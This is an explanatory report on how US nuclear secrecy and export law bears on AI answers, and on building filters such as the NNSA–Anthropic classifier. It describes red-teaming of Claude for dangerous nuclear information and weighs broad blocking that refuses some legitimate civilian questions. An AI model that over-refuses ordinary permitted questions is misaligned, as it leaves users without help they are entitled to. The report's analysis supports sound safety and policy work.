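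Declassified weapon information can therefore remain restricted if it meets the other conditions, so a filter designer can't assume that all declassified information is harmless. But Part 1017 is narrow and would not normally cover a private engineer's own explanation of a civilian plant, which is neither government information nor about a defense program. In 2008 the department estimated that fewer than five federal entities had access to information in this category.

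Under Part 1017, officials also may not control a document that is already widely available. A commenter on the 2008 revision worried that a "highly motivated malefactor" might ask professional librarians to find an old report. The department answered that a report anyone can find in a library, with or without help, counts as widely available. Officials may still control the same information in a different document that is not widely available.

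That answer is sensible for documents, since the government cannot recall a report from every library. It is less helpful for AI models, because a model may explain the report, correct it and adapt it to the user's situation as well as find it. Part 1017 does not address how dangerous that extra help would be.

### Could an AI answer be controlled assistance?

Read literally, Part 810 could apply to a chatbot's answer. The rules cover corporations under US jurisdiction, which would include an American AI company. They define assistance to include instruction, training, working knowledge and consulting, without specifying whether a human has to provide it. According to the Department of Energy's *Part 810 Conference* page, controlled transfers may include "the transfer of knowledge and expertise".

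Export rules can apply even when the user is in the United States, because sharing controlled technology with a foreign citizen there can count as a "deemed export" to that person's country.

The company's best defense would be that its model only repeated public information, which Part 810 exempts, but the department's caution about nonpublic analysis of public information is an obstacle. That FAQ entry concerns a company using material from NRC databases in seminars for a foreign customer, which is similar to a chatbot explaining the same material to one user.

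The older rules were more explicit. The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) excluded from "public information" any technical "embellishment, enhancement, explanation or interpretation" that was not itself public. The 2015 revision replaced that definition with a shorter one that omits this language. The FAQ suggests that the department still holds much the same view, though an AI company could argue that the change narrowed the controls.

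The company might also argue that anyone can ask its chatbot the same question, so the answer is generally accessible. This argument would be stronger for a free service that gives everyone similar answers than for a paid one that analyzes a customer's private files. Even with the free service, the answer may not exist until a user asks for it. The government would also have to connect the answer to the production of special nuclear material abroad. That would be difficult for a student's exercise and easier for advice to a foreign enrichment plant.

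The consequences would vary with the subject and the country. The Department of Energy (2026) says that American companies can export some controlled nuclear technology to 51 destinations, now including Thailand, under a general authorization that requires no advance approval. They still have to report these activities, generally within 30 days of starting them. The general authorization would not cover enrichment or reprocessing. A chatbot company that followed the literal reading would need to know each user's citizenship and file reports about ordinary reactor questions, which seems unworkable for a public service.

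The Energy Department does not appear to have said publicly whether it reads the rules this way. Its FAQ, whose latest dated additions are from April 2019, does not mention AI. A company can ask the department for advice and normally gets an answer within 30 days. But only a written interpretation by the department's General Counsel is binding, unless the Secretary authorizes otherwise. The maximum civil penalty for violations was $112,131 in 2022 and rises with inflation, and willful violations can be crimes.

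The Commerce Department has addressed a related question, though its concern was cybersecurity. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes a letter the department sent to Anthropic on June 12, 2026. The letter required a license before any foreign person could use the company's Mythos and Fable models, even inside the United States. Anthropic said it could not block only foreign users at short notice, and it disabled the models for everyone. Two weeks later, the department exempted certain trusted partners from the requirement for one model, Mythos 5.

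The letter treated remote access to a model as an export. Mayer Brown points out that Commerce had said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export if the user received no technology or source code. Congress was also considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests some legislators thought it lacked that power. By the end of June, an Anthropic customer had sued to overturn the directive.

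Commerce acted under different laws, so its letter does not determine what Part 810 means. Commerce also controlled access to whole models regardless of what users asked, whereas the application of Part 810 would depend on the technology in a particular answer. Still, the episode shows that an agency may apply old export rules to AI in a new way with little warning, and that separating users by nationality can be difficult even for a large developer.

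For now, it is safest to treat the question as open. An answer that repeats a textbook is probably outside Part 810, while a tailored analysis for a foreign enrichment plant looks much like the consulting that the rules already control. Most nuclear conversations fall between these two cases, and neither the definitions nor the FAQ specifies where assistance begins. A filter aimed at weapons would not solve this legal problem, because it would allow many answers about reactors that could be controlled exports.

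### What a filter designer can use

Judging requests by their level of detail is the easiest idea to borrow from the secrecy rules. A filter could pass a question about why power stations need enriched fuel but examine a request for plant specifications more closely. Length is a poor measure of detail, since a long history of the enrichment industry may help a weapon builder less than two sentences that answer a precise technical question.

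The idea of critical steps helps identify which details matter most. Someone could discuss an enrichment plant's payroll, fire drills and waste records at length without explaining how to enrich anything, and a filter that reacted to detail alone would flag many of those conversations. But the public rules do not identify the critical steps, so the filter's designer needs judgments from people who know the technology, preferably including some who can say what a newcomer could not easily work out alone.

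Stated purpose deserves less weight than either. In the 2015 rulemaking, industry groups asked for an exemption for sales and marketing, and the department said it would judge a transfer by its content, not its intent. Controlled data is still controlled when a company discloses it at a trade show. The same approach suits a filter, which cannot verify that a user works at a power station. A claim of civilian purpose may help explain an ambiguous question, but it should not justify giving an answer that would be dangerous if misused.

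People have an obvious reason to lie about having a peaceful purpose and much less reason to invent a violent one, so a filter can reasonably give more weight to a stated wish to build a weapon. It may still be wrong, because novelists and students write about bombs too. The surrounding conversation usually helps more than a single statement, especially if the technical questions fit the user's stated purpose.

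## Can an AI system's answer be secret when all its sources are public?

Under the broadest reading of the Atomic Energy Act, if a model trained only on published books and articles accurately explains something the US government keeps secret, that explanation is Restricted Data as soon as it exists. The closest precedent, a 1979 case about a magazine article, ended before an appeals court could decide it.

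### Born secret, whoever the author is

The Act's definition of Restricted Data covers "all data" on its three subjects, with no exception for facts found in a library or a private person's own calculations. On a literal reading, a physicist with no government connection can create Restricted Data while working alone.

Princeton researchers Zhang and Henderson take this view in *AI “Born Secret”?*, writing that the doctrine would apply even to an undergraduate who discovered the information independently. But creating a secret is not necessarily a crime. The penalties they describe apply to people who communicate, receive or tamper with Restricted Data intending to injure the United States, or with reason to believe the data will be used to injure it.

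### Public facts that become secret together

Part 1045 of the Code of Federal Regulations has two rules under which unclassified facts can become classified in combination. The first, on association, applies when two or more facts together make a classified statement. Suppose one document names the military unit that handles a certain weapon, and another gives the unit's location. Neither fact is secret, but together they reveal where the weapon is. A derivative classifier may classify a document that makes the connection.

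The second rule, on compilation, concerns large collections of often similar items. The "selection, arrangement, or completeness" of a collection may add enough value to justify secrecy, even if no single connection between items reveals a secret. A reading list of several hundred published papers could qualify if an expert's choices showed which lines of research mattered. A derivative classifier may make the decision if a classification guide covers the compilation. Otherwise, the Director of the Office of Classification makes the decision on Restricted Data.

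People often use chatbots for this kind of selecting and arranging. Both rules allow an official to classify the result but don't require it, so a combination of public facts is not automatically secret under them. The rules also assume that somebody will review the document, whereas a chatbot's answer normally goes straight to the user.

Restricted Data stays classified after it leaks, so a model trained on the open web may have learned classified facts from ordinary websites. The developer can't ask an official which facts these are. People with access to Restricted Data are not allowed to confirm that something in the open literature is secret or technically accurate, because a confirmation can do more damage than the leak.

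Under one exception, the Director cannot classify new information as Restricted Data if the department has already declassified its subject and the information has spread widely in the open literature.

### The *Progressive* case

In February 1979, the freelance writer Howard Morland finished an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. He had written it for *The Progressive*, a magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, after interviewing scientists and Energy Department employees. The magazine sent the department a copy and asked it to check the technical accuracy. Officials concluded that a significant portion was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite it. The magazine declined, and the government sued to stop publication.

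The magazine argued that its article contained only information any diligent person could find. The government replied that some of the information had never been public. It said that publishing the rest could still be dangerous, because the article explained concepts that nobody had previously disclosed "in conjunction with one another".

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Warren sided with the government after reading statements from experts on both sides. He found that the article contained concepts that were vital to the bomb and not publicly available. He also gave weight to Morland's skill. Even where the facts were public, Morland had needed to recognize which ones were relevant, ask the right questions and guess well. Warren compared this to how the physicist G. I. Taylor calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a magazine photograph.

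Warren doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, since a hydrogen bomb also requires a large industrial base and a team of scientists. But he thought the article could help a medium-sized country develop one faster by avoiding some dead ends.

That left the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech and of the press. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are orders that block publication in advance. In 1971, the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of US decisions on Vietnam. Warren considered that case different because the Papers were historical, the government had given no convincing account of how they would harm national security, and no specific statute was involved. He also reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously infringe its rights, but wrongly allowing publication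 could contribute to nuclear war, which would be irreversible.

He proposed mediation, as the Federation of American Scientists had suggested. When that failed, he issued a preliminary injunction against publishing the Restricted Data in the article while the case continued. He believed it was the first order of its kind in US history.

The case never reached a final judgment. In September 1979, a Madison newspaper printed a letter containing similar information, and the government dropped the case. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on October 1 (*United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, 1979). The magazine published Morland's article in November (Parker, *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, 2009).

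Parker thinks that Warren's opinion is still a precedent for later decisions about secrecy. The precedent is weak because a single district judge's preliminary ruling does not bind other courts, and Warren had to find only that the government was reasonably likely to win. He also did not have to decide whether the government can suppress an article made entirely of public facts, since he had found that some of Morland's concepts were not public. An AI answer assembled entirely from published sources would raise that undecided question.

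His point about skill could support either side in an AI case. A model that picks out and connects the relevant facts does much of the work he credited to Morland, so its answer might be as sensitive as Morland's article. But if many models can make the same connections for anyone who asks, a company could argue that the answer is no longer hard to obtain.

### Earlier work from open sources

Others had shown before Morland how far someone could get without secret documents. In the 1960s, the nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, ran the Nth Country Experiment, in which it asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a nuclear explosive using only public information. The laboratory concluded that they had produced a credible design. In 1976, John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, wrote a paper setting out a bomb design based on public sources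 to show that plutonium needed stronger protection. Neither project built a weapon to test its design.

The two projects differ legally. The Livermore physicists worked for a government laboratory, which could keep their results secret, while Phillips was a student working privately. Zhang and Henderson write that the government classified his paper and made it illegal to distribute. If so, his case more closely resembles a chatbot's answer than the Livermore experiment does.

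### When a private invention becomes secret

Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify privately generated information, and they must do so in writing. The department must then publish a notice, which need not describe the information. According to Secrecy News (2001), a newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists, the department adopted this procedure in the late 1990s after public interest groups objected to the whole idea of privately generated Restricted Data.

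This procedure is hard to reconcile with the idea that private discoveries are born secret, because it is unclear what the Secretary's decision adds if the discovery is already secret. The older version of the rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Privately generated restricted data*, referred to classifying "RD which is privately generated", as though the information were already Restricted Data. The current version refers to classifying privately generated *information* as Restricted Data, which suggests that it becomes secret only when the Secretary decides. But new information is presumed secret until the Director decides, and that presumption has no stated exception for private work.

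The Department of Energy used the procedure for SILEX, a laser process for enriching uranium. An Australian company, Silex Systems, had been developing it since 1992, and the American company USEC bought rights to it in 1996. The department's *Record of Decision To Classify Certain Elements of the SILEX Process* (June 2001) announced that the Secretary had classified parts of the privately generated information as Restricted Data. A department official called the classification process "non-adversarial", and the owners did not contest it.

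SILEX was probably not the first private technology that the government classified. Secrecy News once called it a unique case but later published a correction. The director of the Office of Classification recalled at least one other case, which involved a similar laser technology. His predecessor, Bryan Siebert, recalled that in the early 1970s the government considered some of KMS Fusion's laser fusion work classified. Both men were speaking from memory, and SILEX may still have been the first case under the newer procedure. Neither mentioned Phillips's paper in the published account, so there is some doubt about whether the department ever formally classified the paper.

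In 1972, the Atomic Energy Commission, the government agency that then oversaw nuclear secrets, also told "any person" working on isotope separation to notify it once they had demonstrated a process, so that it could advise them on secrecy. This was feasible for a small number of laboratories and companies, but it would be much harder for a chatbot's operator, who may not know that an answer contains anything new.

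### Could model outputs be Restricted Data?

Zhang and Henderson argue that a model that gives instructions for a nuclear bomb may be communicating Restricted Data, even if it put them together from public sources. They think there is a "high chance" of liability. They say the Energy Secretary or the NRC could subpoena a developer to examine a model's outputs. The Attorney General could ask a court for an injunction before any violation occurred.

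The case for treating an AI system's answer as secret is strongest when the answer repeats something the government has already classified, as Morland's article did. Secrecy News points out that the *Progressive* dispute was about information the government had generated and classified, not a new invention. Morland had worked independently, but Judge Warren still blocked publication.

It is weaker when a model produces something new. The rule on private information would then seem to require a written decision from the Secretary or Deputy Secretary, which Zhang and Henderson's post does not discuss. Nobody could make such a decision for every doubtful answer, but the Secretary could classify a particular discovery once, and that decision would cover the same information in later answers. The government might also argue that Part 1045 sets only the department's procedure and cannot narrow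 the Act. A company would reply that the department has to follow its own rules.

Part 1045's requirement for official review before publication would also cause trouble if officials applied it literally to AI models. The operator of a live chatbot would have to hold back any answer whose classification was in doubt until officials had read it. The department could more easily review an open-weight model, which anyone can download, because there is a single release to examine. But the reviewers would still have to work out what the model could say, without a finished document to read.

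### Could the model itself be secret?

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Zhang and Henderson suggest that weights might be "born secret" if they hold nuclear information that the public can retrieve. A closed model runs on the company's own computers. If the company can block it from revealing the information, they argue, perhaps only its outputs would be secret. With an open-weight model, filtering is extremely difficult, and the developer cannot recall the model after release.

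The eCFR complicates this distinction by defining classified matter as anything in physical or electronic form that "contains or reveals" classified information. If a model's weights contain a secret, adding a filter does not obviously change their status, just as locking a cabinet does not declassify the papers inside. The filter may still matter for liability, because a company that keeps its weights private and blocks the answer has not communicated the secret to the user.

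It is also unclear when a model's weights "contain" a fact. They plausibly do if the model can recite a leaked document that states it. But a model that could work out the same fact from basic physics, given enough prompting, is more like a textbook, which is not secret just because a clever reader could derive a secret from it. Many cases would fall between these two, and a developer might not be able to tell which kind of model it had.

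### What the company would have to know

Warren applied the part of the Act that covers a person who has "reason to believe" that someone will use the data to injure the United States or to give a foreign nation an advantage. Zhang and Henderson say he assumed this condition was met once he had found the information potentially harmful. They argue by analogy that a court might infer that an AI company had reason to believe its model was dangerous, especially if the company had warned of the danger. They cite Anthropic's October 2024 statement that models were getting substantially closer to posing real chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

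This goes somewhat further than the facts of the case support. The department's General Counsel telephoned the magazine's editors to say that the article contained Restricted Data and that publishing it would injure the United States, and another official repeated the warning in person the next day. Compared with that specific notice, a company's general warning about future models is much weaker evidence that it knew about a particular answer. The company would be in a different position if officials showed it a dangerous output and it did not change the model.

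A developer that tests carefully and publishes its findings could therefore create evidence against itself. Zhang and Henderson want the government to set clear thresholds and tell developers how to test for nuclear secrets. They worry particularly about smaller companies, which may lack the large laboratories' informal contacts in government.

### The First Amendment

In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examine how US courts might treat restrictions on AI. They consider such restrictions sound policy but conclude that the First Amendment probably protects text that people create with a language model. The right belongs to the user, not the model. They think a model's algorithms are probably protected too, but its weights probably are not.

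If they are right, the government could more easily restrict the release of weights than stop someone from publishing a model's answer. But the law on software is unsettled. Mark and Scher discuss *Bernstein*, a 1990s case about whether the government could require a license for encryption software that an academic wanted to publish. A district court accepted that the software was speech, but the case ended without a binding precedent.

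They discuss secrecy for AI research, not for AI answers about nuclear topics, though they use the Atomic Energy Act as their model. They expect courts to treat compulsory secrecy for such research as a classic prior restraint, which is presumptively unconstitutional. The government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. Warren found that Morland's article met a similar test because it could speed up other countries' work on hydrogen bombs. The government would find such a threat much harder to show for a summary of facts already available in libraries, because it would have to identify the harm that the summary added.

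The First Amendment restrains the government rather than private companies, so an AI developer can generally choose not to answer nuclear questions without proving that the answers are secret or dangerous. A legal challenge would be more plausible if the government required the developer to refuse.

### State laws and public information

Zhang and Henderson also ask whether states can regulate AI models' nuclear knowledge. As they describe it, California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 and the governor vetoed, would have made developers liable if a model produced novel or nonpublic weapons information that led directly to mass casualties. They argue that the Atomic Energy Act already regulates the nuclear part of this harm and may leave no room for state rules on it, which lawyers call field preemption. The Act does not affect state rules on biological or chemical weapons.

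Congress could also override state AI laws directly. LawAI's *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws* describes two attempts in 2025. The House passed a moratorium on state AI regulation in May, but Congress removed it from the final budget bill. In November, Republicans tried to add a preemption provision to the annual defense bill, but it did not become law either.

Zhang and Henderson's objection applies less to California's later law, SB 53, because it mainly requires large developers to publish and follow their own plans for managing catastrophic risks, including a model giving expert-level help with a nuclear weapon. The law excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than an AI model. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that would bring it closer to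 California's law, appears to take much the same approach.

The California exclusion clearly covers a model that repeats an encyclopedia article. It is less clear whether the exclusion covers a model that combines facts from fifty articles, because each fact is public but the combination may not exist anywhere in a similar form. If someone posts a classified document on a public website, a model that repeats it may fall within the exclusion, even though the information is still Restricted Data under federal law.

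## How can a company build a filter when the full criteria are classified?

Engineers usually build a filter from examples. They collect texts, ask experts to label each one as harmful or harmless, and train a program to reproduce the labels. In the nuclear case, the experts best able to label the hardest examples hold security clearances, and the law limits what they can tell people who don't. They can't share a classification guide, and even one label may reveal classified information.

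### When a label counts as a comment

The Energy Department's "no comment" policy, section 1045.65 of *Management of Restricted Data* in the Code of Federal Regulations, prohibits confirming leaked nuclear secrets. It also covers published information that a cleared person suspects is secret.

The Department of Energy's *Classification Bulletin GEN-16, Revision 2* (2014) defines a comment broadly, as any activity that would let a person without access find the classified information or confirm that it is classified or accurate. The department lists the bulletin among its policies on its *Classification Policy, Guidance & Reports* page.

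Training slides from the Department of Energy (2014) give examples of what counts as a comment. If an employee finds a secret in the third paragraph of a public web page, sending a colleague the link with the note "FYI" is not a comment, but adding "Check out paragraph 3" is. Joking that a published weapon design would never work is also a comment, because it reveals something about the design's accuracy.

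An AI company might ask a cleared expert which of a thousand published passages about uranium a filter should block. If "block" meant "secret", each mark would point to classified information, just as the comment "Check out paragraph 3" would. Collecting only the blocked passages would also break another rule in the bulletin. Employees may collect open publications on a general subject such as nuclear weapons, but they may not limit the collection to publications that contain secrets. A derivative classifier would have to review the marked copies and protect them at the level the guides gave. The training set would then be classified, and the company's engineers could not use it.

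Marking passages by accuracy causes the same problem. A filter could reasonably ignore technical nonsense, since it helps nobody. But if an expert lets a passage through because the method it describes would fail, the expert confirms to everyone who sees the mark that the method doesn't work.

Classification rules allow cleared employees whose job includes unclassified discussions of a classified subject to comment on specific information that they know is unclassified. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, authors who want to make as much of a document public as possible should move classified material into a separate addendum. An agency can therefore write useful guidance for outsiders if it withholds the classified part. The list that the NNSA wrote for Anthropic fits this pattern.

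### What the NNSA and Anthropic did

The work began in April 2024, when NNSA staff started red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet, trying to make it produce dangerous nuclear information. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, the pilot ran through February 2025 and extended to the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic prepared Claude for government use through its partnership with Amazon Web Services (AWS). Anthropic believed the pilot was the first use of a frontier model (one of the most capable available) in a top secret environment. In October 2024, President Biden issued a memorandum calling on the Energy Department and other agencies to test AI models in classified settings.

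The secure setting was important because a tester's question can reveal as much as the answer. If a weapons expert asks a model whether a particular value is right, anyone who reads the log learns which value the expert had in mind. With an ordinary account, that log could end up on the company's servers. In a secure environment, NNSA staff could use everything they knew when writing questions and judging answers.

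Anthropic did not disclose the findings, but it told Axios it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organizations. Presumably, then, the NNSA had given Anthropic at least some of the findings, or intended to.

Anthropic says the two sides began work on a filter after a year of red-teaming. The table shows what each side appears to have seen.

| Step | What the NNSA saw | What Anthropic saw |
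|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Its own questions and the model's answers | Probably some findings |
| Writing the risk indicators | The secret criteria and the red-teaming results | The finished list |
| Building the filter | No described role | The list and its own filter |
| Making test prompts | The example prompts it supplied | Those examples and hundreds of prompts it generated from them |
| Checking the labels | The filter's results on the test prompts | The NNSA's feedback |
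| Running the filter on real traffic | No described access to users' conversations | A percentage of Claude traffic |

The main thing the government gave Anthropic was a list of risk indicators. Anthropic says the list was meant to distinguish potentially concerning conversations about weapons development from benign ones about energy, medicine or policy, and that the list's classification level allowed the NNSA to share it. That does not make the list public, because the government can control a document without classifying it, as it does with the unclassified parts of its classification guides.

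Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams turned the list into a filter. The NNSA could not share its classified knowledge with Anthropic, and Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations with the government, so they tested the filter with synthetic (invented) prompts. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 of these prompts and cites a company spokesperson who said Anthropic had generated them to protect privacy.

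Axios reported that Anthropic used synthetic prompts to train the filter as well as test it, while Anthropic describes them only as tests. If the company trained and tested on the same prompts, the results would make the filter look more accurate than it is. Using separate batches would avoid most of this problem.

The NNSA came closest to breaking the no-comment rule when it checked the labels. Anthropic ran the prompts through the filter and sent the results to the agency, which confirmed that the scores matched the expected labels. Anthropic then revised its approach based on the agency's feedback, and the two repeated the process.

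Anthropic does not explain how the agency reconciled this with the rule, but the design of the test probably helped. The prompts were not passages from published documents, and each label marked a whole exchange as harmful or benign without indicating whether any fact in it was secret or correct. A request for a bomb design is harmful even if its terms are vague and mistaken, so labeling it harmful reveals nothing about physics.

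A prompt is harder to classify when it looks harmless under the shared list but touches on something the reviewer knows to be sensitive for a secret reason. If the reviewer marks it as harmful, the company can compare the mark with the list and infer that the list omits something. If the reviewer marks it as harmless, the engineers will build that mistake into the filter. The reviewer might drop the prompt from the test, but this leaves a gap in the filter. The reviewer might instead have the company treat the whole surrounding subject as sensitive so that the prompt doesn't stand out, but the filter then blocks more civilian questions.

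### What a shareable list leaves out

The most obvious loss is detail. A classification guide may distinguish a classified fact from a closely related unclassified one, while a list for outsiders may be able to name only the subject they share. A filter based on the list would then either block harmless questions on that subject or let through some that involve the classified fact.

Losing the reasons behind the indicators may matter more. Users will make requests that the NNSA didn't anticipate when it wrote the list, and engineers can handle those better if they know why each indicator is there. The engineers can ask the agency about a difficult case, but its answer is subject to the same secrecy rules as the list.

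The company also can't measure what the list leaves out. Anthropic generated its test prompts from examples the NNSA had chosen to share, so the high detection rate in that test shows mainly that the filter matches the part of the government's knowledge that could be shared. If the NNSA left a dangerous subject off the list to keep it secret, it probably left it out of the examples too.

The loss is probably modest. Some nuclear secrets, such as where the US deploys its weapons, have little to do with building them. A filter can also recognize a dangerous question without containing the answer, just as a bank clerk can refuse a stranger who asks for the combination to the safe without knowing it. Anyone can recognize an open request for help with a bomb.

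This argument is weaker in the gray zones, because a shareable list probably can't fully identify the critical steps. The hardest user to catch with such a list would be an experienced engineer in a state program, who doesn't need to mention weapons.

The list of indicators can also go out of date. It reflects what NNSA staff learned from red-teaming particular Claude models, so a more capable later model may require new indicators.

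### Why a more exact filter could leak

In principle, the NNSA could avoid these losses by training the filter itself, using the secret criteria, and giving Anthropic only the finished program. Anthropic would receive no classified documents, but people could learn some of the secrets by watching what the filter blocked.

The Energy Department's slides illustrate the same problem with a press conference. A reporter asks an official whether there are nuclear weapons in country X, then country Y, then country Z. The official answers "No", "No" and "No comment", which suggests to everyone in the room that there are weapons in country Z. If a filter blocked only the true statement about country Z, its users could draw the same conclusion. Spam filters don't have this problem because the fact that a message is spam isn't secret. When the criteria are classified, each block reveals more the more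 closely the filter matches them.

How much outsiders could learn from a filter depends on what they can see. A filter that only marks conversations for later review shows users nothing, though employees who read its scores could still learn from them. The company could learn even more by running any number of texts through its own copy. Trained models can also retain parts of their training data. A filter that contained or revealed Restricted Data would be classified matter under Part 1045, and the company could not run it on ordinary servers.

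The same concern applies, on a smaller scale, to the labels the government returns after a test. Each yes-or-no label carries at most one bit of information, so labels on 300 prompts carry at most 300 bits. If the agency reported only how many prompts the filter classified correctly, the result would be one of 301 possible numbers, or at most a little over eight bits. The company would learn even less about particular facts if the agency also kept the prompts secret.

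These figures measure the amount of information, not its importance. Whether a certain method works is a single bit, but it could be the one most worth protecting. Small disclosures can also add up if the company submits many slightly different versions of its filter and compares the scores. An agency could reduce this risk by limiting the number of rounds or reporting only whether the filter passed.

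### Blocking a wider area

Because a "no comment" can be revealing, the Energy Department's remedy is to give the same reply to every question on a sensitive subject. Its bulletin suggests "We do not comment on this type of information." A filter can do the same by blocking a wide range of content related to each secret. A user who is blocked then learns only that the subject is sensitive, which is often clear from the public rules anyway.

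A company can block broadly without clearances or government help, but the filter will then refuse some legitimate questions. This would affect few civilians if the blocked topic is the detailed design of nuclear explosives, but many if it is the nuclear fuel cycle. A developer could sensibly block broadly on explosive design and save the finer indicators for the fuel cycle.

### Hiring people with clearances

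A company could instead employ people who are allowed to read the guides. They could compare the shareable list with the guides and see where the list falls short. Some derivative classifiers already work for contractors, so private employment is not in itself an obstacle.

Cleared employees would have trouble using what they had learned. The no-comment rule would apply to conversations with uncleared colleagues, including engineers they work beside. If a cleared employee read a guide and then tightened the filter on one narrow subject, the change could amount to a comment. The revised filter might also need an official review.

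Cleared staff might find it easier to reduce over-refusal, because they could tell colleagues that a particular fact is unclassified. But the pattern of their approvals could still reveal classified information. If they approved nine of ten similar topics and said nothing about the last, their silence would suggest that it was classified, repeating the official's mistake at the press conference.

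### Scoring the filter in a classified environment

The government could also run the company's filter in a classified environment, test it on secret prompts and return only an overall score. NNSA staff red-teamed Claude in a similar setting, but they tested the model rather than the filter. The score would show how much accuracy the filter loses by relying on indicators the government can share, a loss Anthropic can't measure on its own.

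But engineers could not tell from a score alone what to fix. The agency could add a general hint, such as a broad subject where the filter did badly, but more specific hints would reveal more about the classified criteria. The method also suits tests better than live traffic, because sending users' conversations to a government system for scoring would sacrifice the privacy that Anthropic used synthetic prompts to protect.

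The government would also need to keep its copies of the filter and model up to date. In FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*, NNSA head Brandon Williams calls AI a "real challenge" for the agency because industry invests far more in it than the government does. He says the agency could not keep up if buying technology still took five to seven years, and he sees cloud services as part of the solution.

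On June 30, 2026, the NNSA (2026) announced a cloud environment for Secret/Restricted Data, built with AWS. The agency says it is the first cloud to receive enterprise authorization for such data. The environment will connect the NNSA's laboratories, plants and other sites, and host the agency's first projects under the Genesis Mission, a federal program to speed up scientific discovery with AI.

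The announcement does not mention testing companies' models or filters in the new cloud, although it looks like a suitable place to test a filter against secret criteria. The new cloud differs from the one the NNSA used for Claude in more than its security level. Restricted Data is a category rather than a level, so approval for Top Secret material does not necessarily cover it. The NNSA's claim that the new cloud is the first of its kind suggests that the environment used for Claude lacked this authorization, although the agency may have had another arrangement for discussing Restricted Data there.

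A classified environment could also host software that helps derivative classifiers review documents. Engineers could train it on documents with paragraph-by-paragraph secrecy markings, and only cleared people would see its suggestions, so leakage would be a smaller concern. Under Part 1045, a trained person would still have to make each decision. Even if the government could release the software, it would be a poor substitute for a company's filter, because it would be trained to identify secret information rather than information that would help someone build a weapon. Officials might still use it to score a company's filter by running both on the same conversations and examining those where the two results differed.

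### Using only unclassified knowledge

A company can avoid the secrecy problem by building its tests from unclassified knowledge. OpenAI did this in 2024 to test its o1 model on nuclear and radiological weapons. It was testing the model's abilities rather than a filter, but a company could write test prompts for a filter the same way.

OpenAI's *o1 system card* (December 2024) describes a test in which nine specialists questioned a version of o1 that had not been trained to refuse. A senior member of OpenAI's national security team recruited the specialists, and the company screened them for relevant industry and government experience. They rated each conversation on a scale from Low to Critical risk, and additional experts reviewed any rated High or above. These reviewers lowered the four High ratings, and the final ratings for the 42 conversations were 32 Low and 10 Medium.

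OpenAI also used two sets of multiple-choice questions written by Jake Hecla, a nuclear engineer at MIT. The first had 222 questions on nuclear engineering, with an emphasis on nonproliferation. The second had 87 questions that required expert knowledge, including practical knowledge that people rarely write down. The released version of o1 answered 70% of the second set correctly.

OpenAI concluded that the released model could not meaningfully help anyone develop a nuclear or radiological weapon. But it cautioned that it had used no classified information or Restricted Data, so it could not fully assess certain steps in weapons development. It said a comprehensive evaluation would require working with the Energy Department. OpenAI's *deep research system card*, from February 2025, repeats the caveat for a model that can browse the web.

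The reviewers may well have been right about the four lowered ratings, but if a disagreement had depended on a secret fact, no one could have settled it using unclassified knowledge. A reviewer who knew the fact from government work would also have had to avoid revealing it through the rating.

In return, OpenAI could describe its methods openly so that other researchers could judge them. A filter built this way would probably recognize most requests that an ordinary nuclear engineer would find alarming, which may cover most of what a novice would ask. It would be least reliable where the published literature is wrong or incomplete, because its builders would not know about those errors and gaps.

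Companies can also pool this work. In the Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream*, AI companies develop a shared understanding of nuclear threats, evaluations and protective measures. The forum publishes material only after experts have reviewed it, because a paper on how AI might contribute to nuclear harm could itself be dangerous.

Anthropic said it would share its approach with the forum, and a company spokesperson told FedScoop that other developers could easily implement the tool. Wider sharing would spare each company from negotiating its own list with the NNSA. But every additional company that has the indicators could leak them, so the agency may have to leave out more detail as more companies receive them.

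## How does a list of indicators become a filter that lets civilian questions through?

The NNSA wrote its risk indicators for people to read, so a company has to turn them into labeled examples before it can train a filter. Anthropic's announcement of its nuclear filter gives few details of this step, but the company's researchers have published a general method, and the filter may well use something like it.

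### From written rules to a score

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language for what the filter should allow and block. In the paper's chemical-weapons example, the filter should allow explanations of high-school chemistry and lists of common medications, and block help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. The researchers consider the rules on allowed content essential for limiting over-refusal.

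The NNSA's indicators could supply most of a nuclear constitution's rules on what to block. Part 1045's list of presumptively unclassified areas is less suitable for the rules on what to permit, because it includes reprocessing technology, which a filter can't allow automatically. Reactor engineers, medical physicists and lecturers would probably write better rules, and they wouldn't need security clearances to describe their ordinary work.

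A language model then writes the training examples. Sharma and colleagues used a model that had not been trained to refuse, and had it generate questions in every category, followed by harmful and harmless answers. They also translated and paraphrased the examples, which makes a filter depend less on particular phrases, and added harmless conversations from outside contractors, not from Claude's users.

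In this step, the company deliberately produces the answers it wants to block, and under the broadest reading of the Atomic Energy Act, some of those answers could be Restricted Data. The company could generate only harmful questions, but the filter would then be trained without any examples of harmful answers.

Engineers next train a language model on the labeled examples to score new conversations. The score is roughly the estimated probability that a conversation is harmful, and the filter flags any conversation that scores above a threshold.

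A filter on answers has to work while the model is still writing. Sharma and colleagues' filter gives a new score after every token, a word or piece of a word. The score after t tokens is p(y = 1 | the first t tokens), the estimated probability that the whole answer will turn out harmful (y = 1) rather than harmless (y = 0). Training adds up the errors of all these estimates. Because the filter makes a prediction at every token, the company can stop the answer partway through.

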